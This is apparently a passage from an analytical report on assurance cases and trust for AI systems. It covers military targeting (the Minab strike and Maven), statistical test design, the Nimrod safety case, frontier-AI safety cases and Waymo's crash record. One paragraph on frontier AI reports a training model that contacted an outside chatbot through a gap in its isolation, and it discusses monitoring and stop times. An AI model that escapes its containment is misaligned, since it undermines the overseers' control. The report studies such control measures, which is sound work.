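Assurance is a decision by a named authority about whether a system is fit for a particular use. It has to be made separately from the legal decision to allow a weapon's use, which does not show that the weapon will work. The crew that shot down the Tornado was following the rules. Good judgment by operators does not settle whether the system is fit for that use either.

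### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children.

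The dispute over AI concerns Maven, a targeting system that the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Most of the public evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation. Калинин says Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had used outdated data, old satellite images and Maven. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026) says in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, that Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, and that they also blamed staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. These three accounts repeat one investigation, so their agreement does not confirm its findings. The newsletter's headline also overstates AI's role, because the text lists AI as only one of several causes.

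Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement and Bloomberg's findings could both be true. Maven may have worked as designed and recommended the school because its data were out of date.

The Pentagon's findings could help settle this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says an inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

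Until it does, nobody outside can say whether overtrust contributed to the strike. The people who approved the target may have believed Maven too readily. They may have had doubts but too few staff to check, in which case they relied on Maven without trusting it much. They may also have checked the target against the old images that Maven had used, just as the Patriot crew and its computer both relied on the lack of an IFF reply. Or people working without AI might have chosen the same target from the same data.

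The retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, a human decision doesn't rule out overtrust, since people also decided to fire at the Tornado.

To judge whether the people who used Maven trusted it too much, investigators would need to know what it displayed about the school, including the age of the images. They would also need to know how much time the reviewers had and what other sources they could consult. The reviewers' earlier decisions would help too. If they had often rejected Maven's bad recommendations, overtrust would be less likely. If they had rejected very few recommendations, investigators would still have to find out how many were bad.

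## The assurance case: a proposal to match evidence to each decision-maker

In 2003, Patriot commanders had good evidence that the system could hit missiles, but little about how often it mistook friendly aircraft for them. An assurance case can expose such a gap before a system enters service. It is a written argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

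*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) proposed assurance cases for military AI. The proposal starts with the people who have to make a decision and works back to the tests that would help them. It doesn't depend on measuring anyone's attitude, although Tate's employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, developed the TOAST questionnaire.

### Why trust can't be built in

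Developers can build a system that deserves trust, but Tate thinks executives and researchers are wrong when they say, as they often do, that developers should "build in" trust itself. That trust belongs to other people, who acquire it in different ways. An operator may need months of practice, while a commander may need test results from conditions like those of the next mission. Design choices and testing can't provide all of this.

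The dispute is partly about words. Tate acknowledges that some of these writers only meant that developers should build trustworthy systems. But the wording can affect budgets, because an army that expects a contractor to deliver trust along with the vehicle has less reason to pay for practice time or for trials with ordinary soldiers.

Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, as long as people use it correctly. Its intended users must also dependably use it correctly. Tate includes this requirement because some systems work as designed and still fail with real users. For example, software that helps doctors find cancers in medical images improved their performance in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice it raised costs without detecting more cancers. A possible reason is that people behave differently when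 they know they are in an experiment.

Users can greatly affect how safe a system is. Suppose the software in the unmanned supply vehicle proposes a dangerous route on 2 percent of trips. If operators reject 60 percent of those routes, the vehicle takes a dangerous route on 0.8 percent of trips. If they have mostly stopped checking and reject only 10 percent, the figure is 1.8 percent. An army willing to accept dangerous routes on at most 1 percent of trips should approve the vehicle for the careful operators but not for the careless ones, even though the software is the same.

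Tate's main example of muddled language comes from a 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy and Avril Haines, both former senior national-security officials, and Gabrielle Chefitz. They wrote that the Pentagon's testing should ultimately build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it. Testers would do this "by providing relevant, easily understandable data to inform decision-making".

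Tate replies that this passage merges two needs. A commander needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to authorise using the system in a particular context. For an operator, the aim is appropriate reliance, which also depends on the design of the controls, training and familiarity with the system. Tate adds that Congress wants a reason to fund the system and the public wants to know that it stays within ethical limits.

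The criticism is a little unfair, because Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz do name the two people and their separate decisions. But they propose the same remedy for both. Data can help a commander who has a day to decide, but an operator with ten seconds to accept a route can't consult a test report. Tate's distinction is also incomplete, because a commander can't be sure of the vehicle without knowing how well operators catch its mistakes. The commander's assurance case therefore has to include evidence of how operators rely on the vehicle.

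### A small assurance case

Tate doesn't work through a full case, but the supply vehicle can serve as an example. Suppose the army wants to claim that, with trained operators, fewer than 1 percent of trips in a certain valley will take the vehicle down a road where the pursuer is waiting. Three smaller claims would support this:

- The software chooses a safe road when all the sensors work.
- The software does not treat a road with a dead sensor as clear.
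- Operators reject most of the dangerous routes that remain.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Test trips could support the claim about working sensors, and trips with some sensors switched off could test the claim about dead ones. To test the claim about operators, testers would need to give ordinary soldiers bad routes and count how many they reject.

In the version of the vehicle described earlier, the software treats a dead sensor as one that has detected nothing, so the second claim is false. The developers could change the software, add an alarm and show that operators respond to it, or limit the vehicle to areas where the sensors are well guarded. Without a written claim about dead sensors, testers might run hundreds of trips with working sensors and never discover the problem.

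The people who decide about the vehicle need different versions of this case. The percentages here are invented.

| Who | Decision | Claim | Confidence needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental tester | Does it meet the specification? | The software chooses a dangerous road on fewer than 1% of test trips | 80%, because more tests will follow | 161 trips without a failure, and separate tests with dead sensors |
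| Operational tester | Can typical soldiers complete missions with it? | Fewer than 10% of missions fail | 95% | 29 successful missions in a row, with ordinary operators in realistic conditions |
| Operator | Accept this route or override it? | This route is safe enough now | Depends on the load and the time available | Sensor status on the screen, and practice with both good and bad routes |
| Commander | Send it on this mission? | With these operators, fewer than 1% of trips in this area take a dangerous road | 95%, because lives may depend on the load | 299 trips without a failure in similar conditions, and the operators' record of catching bad routes |
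| Regulator | Allow it on public roads? | It endangers other road users on fewer than 0.1% of trips | 95% | 2,995 trips in traffic without a failure, and tests of deliberate attacks on the software |

Unlike the other decision-makers in the table, the operator needs skill and current information more than a statistical guarantee, because nobody can run 299 trials of the route on the screen.

Tate says the confidence required depends on the risks and benefits of using the system, but gives no method for setting it. One reasonable commander could ask for 80 percent confidence and another for 95. An assurance case doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does require each commander to choose a number before seeing the results.

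The level also changes as a project advances. Tate describes a series of decisions, each with its own case. A safety officer might let the vehicle onto a fenced test range after a few checks of its brakes and stop button, but those checks would be far too little evidence for sending it through a village.

### How many trials a claim needs

The trial counts in the table come from a short calculation. If a vehicle fails on a fraction p of its trips, the chance that it completes n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below p needs enough trips to bring that chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives

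n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trips. At 80 percent confidence it is ln(0.20) / ln(0.99) = 160.1, or 161 trips.

| Claim about the failure rate | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
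| Below 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 80 to 95 percent takes a little less than twice as many trips, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many. The regulator's evidence therefore requires many trips mainly because the claimed failure rate is so low.

Confidence of 95 percent means that a vehicle with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that a vehicle that passes is good enough. If most of the vehicles that contractors submit are bad, a large share of those that pass could be bad too, for the same reason that so many of the Patriot's alarms could be false.

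Good vehicles can also fail the test. A vehicle that fails on only 0.1 percent of trips, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trips. Testers can allow one failure, but they must decide this in advance, and they then need 473 trips to support the same claim. If they instead keep adding trips after a failure until the results meet the requirement, the stated confidence is no longer correct.

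The formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers complete all 299 trips in ten days, and whether the vehicle fails depends entirely on whether mud has blocked the sensors that day. The testers then have ten independent observations, not 299. If the vehicle never fails, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that mud blocks the sensors on fewer than about 26 percent of days.

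The trials must also match real use. Suppose the vehicle never fails when all its sensors work, but fails on 10 percent of trips with a dead sensor. If 2 percent of test trips include a dead sensor, the failure rate in testing is 0.2 percent, and the vehicle has a 55 percent chance of passing. If the enemy destroys sensors in a war, so that 30 percent of real trips include a dead sensor, the vehicle fails on 3 percent of real trips, three times the limit.

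Updates are a further problem because 299 trips with one version of the software are evidence about that version. If the developer retrains the model every month, testers must either repeat the trips or argue that the old results still apply. That argument is easy to make for a new screen colour, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. An assurance case would at least have to include the argument, so that others could challenge it.

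Drift can be harder to notice because the software doesn't change. The pursuer may learn where the sensors are and go around them, so the same model fails more often than it did in tests. Razin and Alexander note that testing of traditional systems can stop at some point because testers assume that reliability changes slowly. For AI, they recommend repeated testing after a system enters service, partly because tactics change quickly in war. A commander could also set an expiry date on the assurance case, or withdraw approval if too many sensors are lost.

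### A checklist and a guidebook

Two documents from 2025 are attempts to turn ideas like these into something Pentagon programmes can use. One is a checklist from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The checklist covers the choices and activities that go into building an AI system. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) call it a trustworthiness metric in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a set of slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental test office.

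The part explained in detail is a checklist of 14 yes-or-no items about a system's requirements. These include whether end users helped to develop the requirements, and whether the requirements specify how to log the system's activity, limit bias, protect privacy and detect when the model needs retraining. The leader of the test team fills in the checklist with the programme manager and other experts. Each answer leads to advice about testing. For instance, if the requirements define the hardware's limits, testers should test up to those limits; otherwise, they should push the hardware until it fails.

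This is a sensible way to plan tests, particularly for testers who are new to AI. The checklist rightly recommends that a programme that has never written down how to replace a faulty model should have to demonstrate how to do it.

But a process checklist doesn't measure behaviour. Two vehicles could get the same 14 answers even if one fails on 0.1 percent of trips and the other on 5 percent. One item is whether the requirements define what happens outside the model's safe limits. A requirement to treat the road as clear when a sensor sends no data would satisfy this item, even though a vehicle that followed it would be dangerous.

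The slides take their definition of trustworthiness from the US standards agency NIST. It concerns whether an information system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its data. The definition doesn't help, because a vehicle could meet it and still drive to the wrong village.

Pomales and Charnetzki want testers to complete the checklist before they settle their test strategy, and don't present it as a substitute for testing. They are looking for partners to validate its recommendations in pilot projects. A useful pilot would check whether programmes with more yes answers have fewer failures later, in testing and in service. If the programmes don't have fewer failures, the checklist may still help testers to organise their work, but its name would be misleading. The checklist is not official policy. The same office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research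 and Engineering, published its formal guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), in the same month.

The other document is a guidebook from CaTE, the Pentagon centre behind the Army's trust survey. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute published it in April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes, Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice wrote the guidebook, which recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It covers both the weapons' trustworthiness and their operators' trust in them. Companion guides cover how to design human-machine teams and how to test AI systems together with their users.

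The guidebook's scope is closer than the MITRE checklist's to Tate's idea of trustworthiness, because the guidebook treats operators as part of what needs testing. The checklist treats users mainly as people who help write requirements and report problems. It is easier to apply, though, since a test team can answer 14 questions in a meeting and get a list of things to test.

Anyone who follows the guidebook's emphasis on operator trust has to measure it, which the Army laboratory that worked for CaTE found difficult. For an assurance case, operators' decisions would be better evidence than their survey scores. If soldiers reject nine out of ten planted false targets in a realistic exercise, that result is useful to a commander whatever they say about trusting the system.

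### Arguments written to persuade

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. They start with the conclusion that it is good enough and look for evidence to support it, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe whatever fits an existing opinion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, describes a safety case as an organised defence of the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, which means the document argues only one side.

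The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

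Those 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Engineers added in-flight refuelling equipment after the Nimrod entered service, so its early record was evidence about a different design. Counting those early years as evidence about the modified aircraft is the same mistake as counting trips made with last year's software.

Tate wants evidence to be "both valid and compelling", but evidence can have one quality without the other. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate describes this as an assurance argument aimed at the psychology of public trust, and says it was irrelevant to regulators. By the formula above, one safe flight shows at 95 percent confidence only that the aircraft fails on fewer than 95 percent of flights. The passengers' willingness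 to fly was some evidence that people close to the airline trusted the aircraft, but those people were not necessarily able to judge its safety.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors should record doubts and counter-evidence next to each claim. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters because they would defeat the claim if true. In the vehicle's case, one defeater might be that operators stop checking routes after a few quiet weeks. Testers could plant ten bad routes in the first week and ten in the fourth. If operators reject seven the first time and only three the second, the authors must improve the training, weaken the claim or list the doubt as unresolved so the commander can see it.

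A list of doubts would help, but the Nimrod shows why it isn't enough. When the contractor handed over its work on the safety case, about 40 percent of the hazards were still marked as open and about 30 percent as unclassified. Officials accepted the safety case anyway. A list of doubts is useful only if the person who approves the system reads it and is free to refuse. The people who write the list also choose which doubts to include, so a critic who doesn't benefit from approval should be able to add more.

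A more basic reply is that having no written argument may be worse. A commander who gets only test results has to guess how they add up to a safe mission. That guess can be just as biased as a written argument, and it is harder to criticize because nobody else can inspect it.

### Safety cases and auditors for frontier AI

AI companies have started to borrow the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. The paper notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and suggests that both companies and governments could use them for AI.

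OpenAI adopted the idea in September 2026, so far more as a goal than as a finished practice. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and reward. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

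In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Later stages rely more on that behaviour. These stages resemble Tate's series of decisions, since each depends on different safeguards and so needs different evidence.

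A recent incident shows what developers would have to prove in a safety case for training. On 20 September 2026, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job did not stop until two and a half hours later. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this would not have helped much in September because most of the delay came before anyone stopped the job. OpenAI also says that research jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision, but a claim about how long a model could stay online would still need evidence about how quickly monitoring detects the connection.

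These reviews mainly give OpenAI's own leaders confidence. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so the company both writes the argument and decides whether it is convincing. That may be adequate for deciding whether to resume a training run, since the company's leaders are the ones who can stop it. Outsiders who could be harmed by a mistake have more reason to want someone else to judge the argument.

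OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which are the right subjects to cover to avoid another failure like Nimrod. OpenAI also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

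On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment as "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

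The companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have nothing to check the company against for the first month. The companies also aim for an independent committee of each board to meet by 31 January to review compliance with the wider agreement.

It isn't clear who these audits are meant to reassure. A board might want to know whether managers are keeping the company's promises, while the government might want to know whether a model could break into computer systems. A hospital that uses the model needs to know how often it makes mistakes with the hospital's patients, which an audit of the company's controls wouldn't reveal. None of the published deadlines covers what the auditors must report, or to whom. If the findings go only to the company,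 the public will learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor examined, which version of the model was audited or what doubts remained.

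## Self-driving taxis: regulators, insurers, passengers and the public

Outsiders can check the safety of self-driving taxis more easily than that of an unreleased AI model, because the US government makes operators report crashes and publishes many of the details. The best-documented service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, says it operated in 14 cities as of September, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

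In 2021, Tate used an imaginary self-driving car to show how many groups have to trust one product. They include federal, state and local governments, passengers, everyone else on the road, insurers, consumer advocates, and the companies that build and run the cars. Tate expected the same evidence to persuade some groups and not others, because they differ in their priorities and technical knowledge. Waymo's service lets us compare that prediction with the evidence these groups actually use.

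| Group | Decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Release new software or enter a new city? | Its own tests and safety case, then crash rates |
| Regulators | Permit, restrict or recall the cars? | Crash reports, investigations and the company's answers |
| Insurers | What to charge? | Liability claims |
| Passengers | Take a ride? | Earlier rides and reputation |
| Other road users | How to behave near the cars, and whether to support them? | Encounters on the street and the news |

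### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
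| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark by dividing the number of crashes in police records for the same areas by the miles people drove there. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. They also raise the injury crash count, because people never report about 32 percent of these crashes to the police. Without that increase, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82.

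The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving their self-driving vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, leaving aside the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers.

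This is good evidence, because researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion by a different method. But they had to use Waymo's own mileage, and they could not calculate rates for its competitors, which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crash each side has. This covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show how often any of them crash.

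The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city, and the IIHS figures imply 76 percent fewer. Both reductions are large, but a city official who quotes one should know which parts of the city the comparison covers.

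Small samples also make crash rates unreliable. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Empty cars also affect the results. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and those crashes are 82 percent rarer too. But empty miles matter to a city that wants fewer injuries. If half of all miles are empty, moving a passenger one mile takes two miles of driving. Waymo would then have about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger miles, which is 64 percent below the benchmark. That is the fairer figure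 when a Waymo ride replaces a trip in someone's own car. (Ordinary taxis drive empty between passengers as well.)

Some advocates object to the human benchmark because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that supports safer streets, calls the human standard "way too low". State highway safety officials have the opposite complaint. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, their association's chief executive says that people expect these cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The average driver is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether Waymo has reduced injuries so far. For a passenger who would otherwise drive carefully and sober, a driver who does the same is a better comparison, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people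 drive.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not yet driven far enough for one. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many miles would be enough, starting from the national rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million |
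| The death rate, to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion |
| The death rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion |

The first row uses the same formula that gave 299 trips for the supply vehicle. The last row assumes an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, and concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

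Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but the 275 million figure applies only if there are no deaths. A crash in Dallas in August 2026 shows how easily one can occur. Police said a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo counts every crash in which its moving car makes contact, whoever is to blame, and the police records behind its benchmark cover crashes on the same basis. This death would therefore count, although another car hit the man first.

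A record without deaths can also be very weak evidence of safety. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. They calculated that human drivers in the same places would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

The 11 billion miles in the table assume an improvement of only 20 percent. Suppose Waymo's cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, about the same as their reduction in injuries. At the national rate, human drivers would average 6.3 deaths in 578 million miles, and would have two or fewer only 5 percent of the time. A fleet that was 80 percent safer would have two or fewer 87 percent of the time. So about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and Waymo could reach that total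 within two years if it keeps up its pace from early 2026.

By then, however, Waymo would have changed its software many times. Its published figures combine all versions because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for each. The company therefore uses a safety case, not these crash rates, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. Crash rates can only confirm or contradict that decision later.

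### Insurance claims

Insurers look at claims, which are a better measure than crash counts of how often other people hold Waymo responsible. If a driver runs into the back of a parked Waymo, the crash is included in some crash counts, but the driver has little reason to file a claim against the company.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of claims from people outside the car. In the first, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and no claims for injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of the second, which covered 25.3 million miles.

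| Waymo compared with | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Recent models with driver-assistance features | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The second row addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than average and would have fewer claims whoever drove them. Waymo took part in both studies, so the results are not independent of the company. The 25 million miles are also less than a tenth of what its cars have driven since.

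An insurer also needs a price for a city where Waymo has no record, which neither study supplies. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that the cars have driven only on urban roads that the company had already mapped. Actuaries handle this kind of problem with credibility weighting. They combine the available record with a more cautious estimate and give the record more weight as it grows. Suppose human drivers in the new city cost 10 cents a mile in claims and Waymo, judging by its record elsewhere, would cost 1 cent. An insurer that gives the record a weight of 60 percent would expect claims of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 cents a mile.

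Tate thought a regulator might tolerate less risk than an insurer would, perhaps because an insurer can charge more when it is unsure and lower the price later. A regulator can limit where and when the cars drive, but it has no similar way to offset its uncertainty about how a car will respond when a child steps into the road.

### Recalls, investigations and the Cruise case

Regulators also look for particular faults, which a good average safety record can hide. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Unlike one human driver's error, a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating why a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. The child had only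 minor injuries, and one such crash would hardly change Waymo's crash rate, but investigators want to know whether the cars handle school zones badly in general.

Regulators depend on company reports for most of this work. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical one. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into the front of a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo wrote the account, and the public version omits the exact date and street names. Teoh and colleagues found similar gaps in nearly all the accounts they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text.

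A crash involving Cruise, a competitor that General Motors owned, began in much the same way. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists a news report headlined "California Says Cruise Lied About Robotaxi Crash Footage, Suspends Operations".

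Another driver caused the first impact, so a regulator who didn't know about the dragging might have treated the crash as bad luck. The footage mattered because the dragging revealed a dangerous fault in how the car behaves after a collision. A crash rate would not show that fault, since this counts as one crash with a serious injury with or without the dragging.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's crash rate in San Francisco was well above that of human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's was below it. Cruise collected those figures while it held its permits, so the crash rate alone had not ended its right to operate. In October, Cruise had a severe crash and was accused of dishonesty, and a single case can't show how much each contributed to Cruise losing that right. The accusation would have damaged Cruise even with a better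 safety record, because a regulator who doubts one of a company's reports has reason to doubt the others, including the mileage used to calculate its crash rate.

Honest reports can also mislead if the reporting rules change. In June 2025 the federal government stopped requiring reports of many very minor crashes, so a drop in reports after that date is not evidence of safer driving.

### Passengers and other road users

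Passengers can tell whether a ride was smooth but not whether it was safe. At Waymo's published rate, someone who takes five-mile trips would be in an injury crash about once in 300,000 trips, compared with about once in 53,000 at the rate for human drivers. Nobody rides often enough to notice the difference, so even frequent customers have to base their trust partly on other people's evidence.

People may choose Waymo because it is cheaper or closer, or because they would rather not share a car with a stranger, so a million rides a month do not prove that passengers trust the cars.

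Tate points out that a self-driving car's safety also depends on people outside it, who never chose to rely on it. How they drive near it depends on what they expect it to do. Waymo's crash types give this some support. Its cars have 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all its injury crashes. In two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, while a Waymo hit another vehicle from behind twice. The Waymo may have stopped where some of those drivers would have expected a human to keep going. Still, human drivers probably get hit from behind at least as often, so these figures don't show that the cars' behaviour surprises people more than a human driver's would.

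### What surveys about self-driving cars measure

The best-known measure of public trust is a survey by AAA, the American motorists' association. In 2018, the year an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63 to 73 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). By January 2025 it had fallen to 61 percent. KQAK's *AAA* reports that another 13 percent would trust the vehicles, up from 9 percent a year earlier, and 26 percent were unsure.

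Attitudes are slightly more favorable in more recent surveys. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Americans may be becoming more accepting of robotaxis. But in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73 percent of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the study.

Surveyed trust is thus much lower than Waymo's crash record seems to justify. Respondents may not be judging Waymo, though, because AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22 percent of Americans in an earlier AAA survey expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision. Someone who has read about a fatal Autopilot crash may have that in mind when answering AAA's question.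 Others may be thinking of Cruise, or of a car they would have to buy. Their distrust could be well calibrated to the system they are picturing, so the low survey results may not mean that people undertrust Waymo.

This is a validity problem, like the one with test pilots who had confused Auto-GCAS with another system. The question also asks about fear, and people can fear flying while knowing it is safe.

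A University of Southern California survey covered ride-hailing companies such as Waymo in a county where Waymo operates, so it came closer to the actual service. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed doubted the cars' safety. Only 5 percent had recently used one, so the overall result is weak evidence of what riders think. If all the recent riders trusted the service and 30 percent of the other residents did, overall trust would be only 33.5 percent.

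Self-driving taxis can be busy even when most of the public doesn't trust them. Five percent of a county with about ten million people is enough to keep a large fleet occupied. The company can do well with those riders, but elected officials still have to answer to the majority who distrust the taxis.

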